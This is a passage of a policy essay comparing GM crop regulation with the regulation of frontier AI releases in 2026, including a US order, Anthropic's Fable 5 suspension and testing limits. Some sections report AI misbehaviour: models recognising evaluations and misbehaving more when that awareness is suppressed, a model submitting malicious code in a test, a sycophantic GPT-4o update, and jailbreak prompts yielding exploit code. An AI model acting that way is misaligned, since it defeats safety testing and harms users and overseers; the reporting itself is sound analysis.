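The Commission replies that it could defend an EU-wide refusal only on overriding grounds of public interest if EFSA considers the product safe, and that it has found no such grounds. According to the critique, EU courts give the institutions broad discretion over food safety and overturn only decisions that are "manifestly inappropriate". The critique is more convincing on the text of the law, which expressly mentions other factors. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a refusal based on those factors, since by 2015 the Commission had never tried one.

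In February 2017 the Commission proposed that the appeal committee should ignore abstentions when it counts a majority. Under that rule, the 19 states that opposed maize 1507 in 2014 could have rejected it, because without the four abstaining states they made up 79% of the states voting and about 68% of their population. The change would have removed governments' easiest way to avoid taking a side, and Mühlböck and Tosun doubted that they would accept it. Parliament was still asking for reform of the procedure in February 2026.

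Parliament demands that the Commission authorise nothing without a qualified majority in favour. That would return the decision to elected governments, but it would turn every deadlock into a refusal. Import licences last ten years, so unless governments changed how they vote, the EU's GM feed supply would become illegal product by product as the licences expired.

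## What must a frontier AI model pass before release today?

Neither American nor European law requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier AI model. In the EU, a new GM maize must go through the food safety authority and two committees of national governments, but a company can release a frontier model after filing documents with the European Commission. American law requires even less. Yet in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

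### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is available, and abilities spread when others copy, steal or reproduce a model. They wanted safety standards, along with registration and reporting duties so that officials could see what developers were building. One way for a government to enforce the standards was to require a licence to train or release a model. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and was too heavy a burden for the models of the time.

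In 2024 Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined how well the US Food and Drug Administration's approval method would suit AI. Approval requires a stable product, because the regulator judges only what the company submits. A medicine is a fixed substance with a stated use, but a frontier model keeps changing after release, and other companies build their own products on it. The regulator would have to decide whether to license the trained model, the finished service or each use, and how large a change would require a new application.

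Approval also works best when tests can estimate how likely a harm is. A drug trial can show that a side effect affects one patient in a thousand. The harm from a frontier model may depend on an attacker nobody has observed, or on an ability testers did not think to look for, so no trial can produce such a rate. A regulator could still refuse a licence, but it would struggle to say what evidence would change its mind, as India's environment minister did with Bt brinjal.

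Carpenter and Ezell's third concern is that AI risks can spread. A medicine mostly harms the patient who takes it, so a regulator can compare that patient's risk with that patient's benefit. A hacker with a capable model can attack people who have never used it. Some of these dangers also begin before release, since thieves can steal the weights and the developer's staff use the model internally, so a rule that starts on the day of sale comes too late to prevent them. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because several companies may train, adapt and deploy one model. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject licensing, but they concluded that governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

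Other critics object to licensing itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that training costs would fall until people without a licence could build capable models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues that governments should regulate harmful uses of a general tool, and that licensing its development would concentrate power in a few companies and the state. Delay is also expensive for a product with such a short life, and keeps the model from people who would use it for defence.

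Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker for frontier models, which few companies can afford to train, than for models a year or two behind. Howard's is harder to answer, because a government that can license companies can also favour some of them. One argument for requiring approval is that release is the last point at which a government can control an open-weight model. Another is that the company has to produce the evidence, by running tests before it can earn anything from the model, whereas under a disclosure or liability rule officials or victims have to find the danger.

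### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the change in US policy to that announcement. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that some officials compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI".

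Industry and parts of the White House resisted. President Trump called off a signing ceremony in May after technology executives had gathered for it. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

Under the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would count. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing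 the model to "trusted partners". The developer may also work with officials to choose these partners, who can get the model well before the public launch.

On paper, the order created a voluntary inspection rather than a licence. It sets no pass mark and no procedure for a model that does badly, and if the government does nothing for 30 days, the developer can release the model. Its section on models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and nobody can sue to enforce any part of the order. It covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify only if it were also good at hacking.

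### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went off the market

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. They had not found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

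On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The directive took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

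The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. When the company repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including rivals' models and its own smaller ones, could write the same code. This is the most detailed public account of the evidence, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. Outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check Anthropic's results by running the same prompts on other models.

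The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. He did not mention any change for Fable 5 in the letter, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

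By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but didn't explain it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Farmers and journalists could read the 15 conditions India attached to its first Bt cotton, but nobody outside the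 talks knows exactly what standard Fable 5 had to meet.

The episode supports Carpenter and Ezell's worry about defining the product. One trained model had become two products with different safeguards, and the government restricted both because of a weakness in one. The version of Fable 5 that returned differed from the one testers had examined before launch. Axios reported that losing the models during the halt also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

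### OpenAI's delay and the unpublished framework

OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

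The voluntary framework that the June order called for was due at the start of August, and a White House official said it was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff briefed companies on it on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, and companies that were not invited did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reported that the plan would leave out cheaper open models, although a government cannot recall open models after release the way it recalled Fable 5.

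In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models, to stop publishing its reviews while the government put the June order into practice, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

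### Is this a licence?

Adam Conner, who wrote both the October Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress article, calls the result "de facto licensing". He argues that the steps together let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, although no single step created a licence. Companies know what happened to Anthropic, so a request from officials now carries a threat. Conner notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, after trying to label the company a supply chain risk. He fears that a president could use this power to give one political party early access to a model, or to hold back a competitor of a favoured company.

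The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. A Commerce spokesman said the department had kept America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The halt was also short. Fable 5 returned in under three weeks, while Bt brinjal has waited almost 17 years. Before the directive, Cooper and colleagues wrote that companies could choose when and how to take part, but expected a company that declined to face criticism if its model later did harm. Conner himself accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in much the same way.

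GPT-5.6 gives the critics better evidence of licensing than the action against Anthropic does, because a finished model waited for officials to agree. The action against Anthropic came after release and resembled a product recall, which governments impose in many industries that have no approval rule. Still, GPT-5.6 is only one model in one summer, and the framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials have treated later models the same way.

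The legal basis is narrower than either side implies. A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but an executive order alone cannot require a company to submit a product for approval. Commerce's power over exports comes chiefly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad. The department's rules also treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The act gives the department no power over what Americans use at home. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users, so a company that verified nationality could have kept serving them.

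It is also debatable whether a customer who sends questions to a model without receiving its weights has received an export. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court settled the point. The 2018 act exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company can appeal mainly within the department that made the decision. OpenAI had even less to appeal, since it had agreed to a request.

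Anthropic objected to the procedure, but it supported a government power to block unsafe releases. In its June statement, it said a law should make the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It warned that the standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every company. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with published reasons and court review.

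### What the alternatives would require

The US and European laws and bills in the table assign responsibilities differently, but none requires an official to approve each model before release.

| Rule | Who tests | Who can block a release | How a company can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026 | The developer, the NSA and CAISI | Nobody under the order; Commerce can restrict foreign access | Mainly within Commerce |
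| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer | Nobody | In court, if the state seeks a fine |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer; the Commission can run its own tests | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | In the EU's courts |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill, 2025) | The Department of Energy | Nobody on the strength of the results, but a developer must take part to release | In the ordinary courts |
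| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | The developer and private verifiers licensed by Commerce | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | To the secretary, then to a federal court |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a disclosure law, and no official judges whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on it by the time of release and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework, follow it and report on risks from models that it uses internally. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. In November 2026, California was still working out how to implement the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to influence rules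 elsewhere in the country and abroad.

The EU AI Act goes further. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce them a year later. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, test the model itself, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National governments do not vote on individual models, so they cannot deadlock over them as they have over GM crops. But this leaves the Commission solely responsible, a position it has complained about with GM crops.

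US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. Developers would not need a particular test result to release a model. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system to Congress, a plan close to the gradual approach Carpenter and Ezell recommended.

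The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The Commerce Department would license these organisations but not the models. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's precautions are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. Australia's gene technology regulator, by contrast, is not allowed to consider benefits.

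The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state what would end it, which Ramesh's moratorium on Bt brinjal never stated clearly. A company could ask for a hearing within ten days, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Apart from constitutional challenges, only a final order could be appealed to the federal district court in Washington, so for the first weeks the secretary would decide appeals against their own order.

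The June directive would probably have failed this test, because the bill excludes help that is already publicly available and, by Anthropic's account, other models could do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for anyone in government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, could argue that export controls were still available.

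The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers over safety disclosure, audits and incident reports, which would threaten much of SB 53. Both federal bills lapse if they have not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

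## How much can testing before release settle?

Regulators have to judge a product before people use it widely, so they depend on tests. GM crops offer a long record of what such tests can settle. Developers have run much the same tests on them since the 1990s, and governments have sometimes paid for larger studies where those left doubts.

### How scientists test a GM crop

Codex Alimentarius, the UN-backed body that sets international food standards, recommends that testing start by comparing the GM crop with a nearly identical plant that lacks the added gene. Scientists measure nutrients, natural toxins and other important compounds in both. People have long eaten the ordinary plant safely, so scientists can concentrate on the differences, as Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019) explain in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*. Scientists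 test the new protein separately because it is always one of those differences.

The Genetic Engineering Approval Committee had its second expert committee review Mahyco's dossier on Bt brinjal. Analysts made 58 comparisons of nutrients in the fruit, leaves and seeds of Bt and non-Bt brinjal and found no notable differences. Chemists at a public institute found the same two main alkaloids in both, in similar amounts. Cry1Ac, the added protein, did not resemble any known toxin or allergen in the databases. It broke down within about 30 seconds in simulated stomach fluid, whereas many food allergens resist digestion. Mice that swallowed up to 4,300 milligrams of the protein per kilogram showed no ill effects. Analysts could not detect the protein after frying or steaming the fruit for one minute, or roasting it for five.

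Laboratories then fed the brinjal itself to animals. Rats received it five days a week for 90 days, and the researchers saw no harm at 1,000 milligrams per kilogram. Chickens ate feed that was up to 10% dried brinjal. At the highest level, a one-kilogram bird ate the equivalent of 67 grams of fresh brinjal, which, relative to body weight, is like an adult person eating nearly five kilograms.

The environmental tests covered pollen, soil and other insects. Researchers planted ordinary brinjal around a Bt plot, out to 300 metres, and tested the ordinary plants' seeds for the Bt gene. They found it in 0.14–0.85% of the seeds, and never more than 30 metres from the Bt plot. In the laboratory, honeybees, ladybirds and lacewings survived Cry1Ac at about 340 times the concentration that kills the borer or stops its growth. In the field, scientists found similar numbers of spiders, ladybirds and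 sap-sucking pests on Bt and ordinary plots.

### The dispute over the brinjal dossier

Brinjal plants make too little Cry1Ac for experiments on insects, so the laboratories used protein from bacteria. Gilles-Eric Séralini, one of the dossier's foreign critics, objected that they had tested the wrong substance. The inserted gene joins parts of two Bt genes, and David Andow's 2010 report also described its protein as similar but not identical to Cry1Ac. The expert committee replied that the brinjal protein was 99.4% identical to natural Cry1Ac and exactly the same as the protein in India's first Bt cotton. The comparison with cotton was a good answer, but the committee carelessly attributed the 0.6% difference to a single amino acid, when 0.6% of a protein with 1,178 amino acids is about seven.

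Séralini also listed differences between animals that ate Bt brinjal and those that did not. Some goats had slower blood clotting, male rabbits ate 95 grams of feed a day instead of 104, and a few rats had diarrhoea. The committee considered these normal variation. It said a difference matters if it is statistically significant, lies outside the normal range and comes with visible tissue damage. This standard is sensible because a laboratory that makes 100 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will find about five "significant" differences by chance.

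But the committee applied its rule generously. It stated that no feeding study had found a statistically significant change, yet its annex reported one in the carp fed the most Bt brinjal. The committee suggested that some of the feed had dissolved in the water, though nobody had measured this. The explanation is plausible, but a critic could fairly have asked for the study to be repeated.

The groups were also small. If a condition affects one rat in ten, a group of ten rats will have no cases about 35% of the time.

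Gurian-Sherman (2009) argued in *No proper testing for Bt brinjal gene flow* that the gene flow tests were inadequate. Critics had told the committee that measuring how far pollen travels does not show what harm the gene would do if it reached wild plants. The committee answered that it would do none, since caterpillars rarely attack brinjal's wild relatives, so resistance would give those plants no advantage. Yet the committee's own description of the borer lists two nightshades and turkey berry, all relatives of brinjal, among the plants where scientists had reported it. No field study in the dossier measured how often the borer attacks them.

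### Two years of feeding rats

The best-known disagreement was over whether 90-day feeding studies were long enough. India's moratorium never led to the longer studies that critics wanted, but the EU paid for some on a different crop.

In 2012 Séralini and colleagues reported more tumours and earlier deaths in rats that ate NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, or drank water containing a glyphosate product. Each group had ten rats, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted the paper in 2013, and another journal republished it in 2014. The European Commission then funded G-TwYST, a four-year project to test the same maize under international standards.

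Steinberg and colleagues used 1,160 rats in three trials, two lasting 90 days and one lasting two years. Maize made up a third of the diet in the long trial and as much as half in one of the short ones. The researchers found no adverse effects from the maize. About 5% of several thousand comparisons showed a difference, the share expected by chance.

Male rats that ate the most maize sprayed with Roundup, a glyphosate weedkiller, died early more often than the control rats. Pituitary tumours killed 17 of them, against 12 controls. The researchers pointed out that these tumours were no more common overall in this group (58%, against 62% of controls), and that these males had gained more weight, which is known to hasten such tumours. Females on the same diet died slightly less often than their controls. The explanation is reasonable but, like the committee's account of the carp, it was offered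 after the result was known.

The trial could also have missed a real effect. With 50 rats of each sex per group, it could reliably detect an increase in a disease that normally affects 1% of rats only if the maize made the disease 16 times as common. For a disease that normally affects 10%, the threshold was about three times. Doubling the number of rats would lower these thresholds only to nine and 2.4 times. Toxicologists testing a single chemical can make up for small groups by giving doses far above what people are exposed to, but they cannot do this with maize because rats that eat too much of it become malnourished.

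Steinberg and colleagues concluded that long feeding trials add little unless scientists have a specific harm in mind, and they said the same of the 90-day rat study that the EU has required for every new GM food since 2013. In an earlier EU project, Zeljenková, Aláčová and colleagues fed rats another GM maize for a year (*One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety*, 2016). That project did not support the 90-day rule either.

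Tests work much better when scientists know what to look for. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Some people are allergic to Brazil nuts, so researchers tested the new protein against their blood. In 1996 they reported that antibodies from eight of nine allergic people bound to it, and Pioneer dropped the soybean.

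### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

In the late 1990s seed companies wanted to sell beet, oilseed rape and maize that tolerate weedkillers to British farmers. The crops had already cleared most of the regulatory hurdles, according to *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*. But ecologists worried that if the crops worked as intended, farmers would kill nearly all their weeds, and insects and birds that depend on weeds would go hungry.

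The government paid a group of public research institutes to find out. They split each field in half and grew the GM crop with its weedkiller on one side and an ordinary crop with the usual weedkillers on the other, so that soil and weather were much the same for both. According to Squire's *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, statisticians calculated in advance that the study would need 60 to 75 fields per crop to detect an effect above the normal variation between farms. The researchers used 266 fields in all. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning* gives the number for each crop.

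| Crop | Fields | Wildlife on the GM side |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies |
| Maize | 68 | More weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Fewer broadleaved weeds, bees and butterflies, but more grass weeds |

The team published the results for the first three crops in October 2003 and for winter oilseed rape in 2005. The differences between the GM and ordinary crops came from the weedkillers and when farmers sprayed them, not from the added gene. GM maize did better because the ordinary maize received atrazine, a very effective weedkiller. *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* notes that the EU has since withdrawn atrazine. In 2004 Joe Perry, one of the statisticians, and colleagues calculated that without atrazine GM maize would still have an advantage,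 but a smaller one.

Campaigners on both sides claimed the first results as a victory, according to CORDIS's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results*. In March 2004 the government accepted the maize with conditions and opposed the beet and the spring oilseed rape. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because of the conditions.

This study was much better than any in the brinjal dossier because the researchers began with a definite question and worked out how much evidence they needed to answer it. The first results came four and a half years after it began. It did not measure yields, and it could not show whether farmers would protect wildlife in some other way or settle how many butterflies a country should give up for easier weed control. The researchers found bigger differences in wildlife between crops than between the GM and ordinary versions of the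 same crop, yet no government requires farmers to get permission to switch from maize to beet.

### What tests of AI models measure

Developers and governments run three main kinds of test on a frontier model before release. They test its abilities by seeing whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a practice computer network or answer expert questions about pathogens. They test its behaviour by putting it in simulated situations and watching whether it lies, cheats or ignores instructions. They test its safeguards by trying to trick it into giving help it should refuse.

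The classified hacking tests under the US executive order of June 2026 measure models' ability to hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. Outsiders had more access in the GM case, where Séralini could read Mahyco's dossier. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, should assess the tests.

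A test of ability can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or given it the right tools. Tests of behaviour, like feeding studies on small groups of rats, can miss rare harms. If testers run 1,000 trials and see no harmful act, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would misbehave about 300,000 times a day.

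Even this assumes that the model acts the same way in a test as in use. Rats do not change their behaviour because they are in a safety study, but models may. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (May 2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later that year, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said during behaviour tests that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

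The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar problem in 2026. In a July test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In October, the institute reported that when it replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone does not show whether the models had become safer or just better at spotting a test.

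People also disagree about what good test results mean. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted that April over its hacking ability. Epoch found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The difference matters for policy because defenders mainly need help finding flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. Epoch could therefore confirm only part of the reason for the restriction.

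Some problems appear only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The weakness Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 also came to light only after the launch.

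### Wrong approvals and wrong delays

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a good one. Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of being harmful. A harmful product would do $2 billion of damage if it stayed in use, and a good one would bring benefits of $100 million a year. The regulator can approve it now or wait a year for a study that will show whether it is harmful.

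An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Approving now has an expected loss of 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million. Waiting has an expected loss of 90% of $100 million, or $90 million, so waiting is better.

Now suppose the regulator can recall the product, and that a recall would prevent 80% of the damage. The expected loss from approving falls to $40 million, so approving becomes the better choice.

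The product might also have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If a recall would prevent 80% of that damage too, this risk adds $200 million to the expected loss from approving, and waiting is again the better choice.

| Situation | Approve now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | $200 million | $90 million | Wait |
| Recall prevents 80% of the damage | $40 million | $90 million | Approve |
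| Recall, plus a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster | $240 million | $90 million | Wait |

If the product can be recalled before the disaster is over, the two choices are equal when the chance of disaster is one in 4,000. If it can't, they are equal at one in 20,000. No existing test of an AI model can distinguish a chance of one in 4,000 from one in 40,000, so in such cases the answer depends on judgement even after extensive testing.

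The example also assumes that the study's result is correct. If the study detects only half of the harmful products, the expected loss from waiting is $190 million, which is hardly better than approving at once if recall is impossible. If the year produces no information and the regulator approves the product anyway, the loss is $290 million, worse than approving at the start. A halt without studies, like India's, therefore needs another justification, such as a political decision that the country does not want the product.

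A developer can recall a closed AI model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but not weights that people have already downloaded. Recall also cannot undo damage, such as a successful attack on a hospital's computers.

A weakness of this reasoning is that a tiny chance of a huge disaster could justify blocking almost anything. The best protection is to apply the same reasoning to delay. Holding back a model that finds software flaws leaves those flaws open for longer, and someone else may release an equally capable model in the meantime. These risks count against waiting, and they are just as hard to estimate.

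### Did GM crops prove precaution wrong?

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones. It criticised the design of many animal studies but also drew on other evidence, such as cancer rates. These had followed similar patterns in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, and in western Europe, where they had eaten little. The two-year rat study has since supported the report's finding. In 2018 Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues combined 21 years of field data and found that GM maize contained about 29% less mould toxin, probably because insects had damaged it less.

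In the first row of the example above, a regulator who waits will find nine times out of ten that the product was good, and waiting was still the better choice. Good results from GM crops therefore don't show that the precaution was a mistake, though some supporters conclude that they do. To show that a delay was wrong, a critic has to show that the evidence available at the time already made serious harm unlikely enough to justify approval, or that waiting was not going to produce more evidence.

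By that standard, caution over food safety was easier to defend in the mid-1990s than in 2010, when American farmers had been growing crops with Cry1Ac for 14 years. The EU's 2013 rule is even harder to defend, because it made 90-day feeding studies compulsory after years of reassuring results. The evidence is less reassuring on farming, where the National Academies found that resistant insects and weeds had become a serious problem, as the pink bollworm had in India.

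The GM record is even weaker evidence about whether AI is safe. Regulators could apply what they learned about Cry1Ac in cotton to Cry1Ac in brinjal, because the protein was the same. But developers release a new AI model largely because it can do things the last one could not, and years of safe use of the old model reveal little about the risks of those new abilities. The GM record also covers only crops that reached the market, after companies had dropped some that failed their tests, such as Pioneer's soybean.

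The GM case does not help opponents of AI much either. Many people feared GM food, and the best evidence now suggests they were wrong about its effects on health, so public alarm about AI is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

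## What happens when people can copy a product that is not approved?

A regulator that waits for more evidence may be wrong to assume that people will do without the product in the meantime. Indian farmers planted Bt cotton before the government had approved any, and they now plant millions of acres of unapproved HTBt cotton, which also survives weedkiller.

### Navbharat 151

Navbharat Seeds, a small company in Ahmedabad run by the plant breeder D. B. Desai, registered a cotton called Navbharat 151 with Gujarat's government as an ordinary hybrid. It was on sale by 2000, and possibly earlier. Growers soon suspected that it contained the Bt gene. In May 2001, 25 to 30 Gujarati farmers travelled 800 miles to the government's cotton institute in Nagpur and asked scientists to test Navbharat 151 and several similar brands for the gene. The farmers were "all smiles" at the results, according to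 Cotton Grower's *10 Years of Bt in India*.

The regulator found out months later. Mahyco, whose own Bt cotton was still in trials, told Frontline (*Waking up to GM cotton*) that it had heard of the rival seed in mid-September, tested it and alerted the authorities. The environment ministry bought a packet of the seed, and a Delhi University laboratory found that it contained the gene for Cry1Ac, the protein in Mahyco's cotton. Two government scientists got the same result from plants near Ahmedabad on 8 October.

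On 18 October the regulator, GEAC, ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn the crop, destroy the harvested cotton and seed, and work out compensation for farmers. The state replied that the crop covered nearly 11,000 acres and that farmers had already picked it twice, according to the Press Information Bureau. One state official told Frontline that 80% of the harvest had reached the market, that farmers had done nothing wrong, and that the government would protect them. On 31 October GEAC relaxed the order, telling the state to buy the remaining cotton, store the fibre, destroy the seed, and uproot the plants only after the harvest. It also told the state to stop farmers from replanting saved seed, without explaining how.

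Desai said he had bred the cotton by ordinary crossing and had not known about the gene. GEAC's P. K. Ghosh did not believe him. The government barred Navbharat from the cotton seed business and prosecuted it, but the case dragged on, according to BioSpectrum India.

The discovery of illegal planting made it much harder for India to refuse Bt cotton. The illegal fields in Gujarat had stayed green through a severe bollworm attack, and Mother Jones' *Biotech's Black Market* reports that the news quickly dispelled some farmers' doubts. Big farmers' groups pressed harder for approval, according to Himal Southasian's *Engineered cotton and manufactured consent*. GMWatch's *Indian state of Telangana to curb supply of GM herbicide tolerant cotton* (2017) goes further and argues that illegal planting effectively forced approval, but the dates suggest a weaker effect. GEAC had told Mahyco to repeat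 its trials before officials knew about Navbharat 151, and it approved Mahyco's hybrids once those trials were over.

### Illegal seed after the approval

The 2002 approval did not cover Navbharat 151, which stayed illegal although it carried the same gene as Mahyco's hybrids. *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2011) estimates how much land was planted with legal and illegal seed. Its figures for illegal seed are rough because they come from seed-industry sources and newspapers.

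| Season | Approved Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal Bt cotton (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

In a 2004 survey of 160 randomly chosen cotton growers in four districts of Gujarat, illegal seed covered 43% of the growers' cotton land and approved Bt seed covered 12%.

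| Seed | Seed cost per acre | Sprays against bollworms | Yield per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hybrid | Rs 609 | 5.3 | 653 kg |
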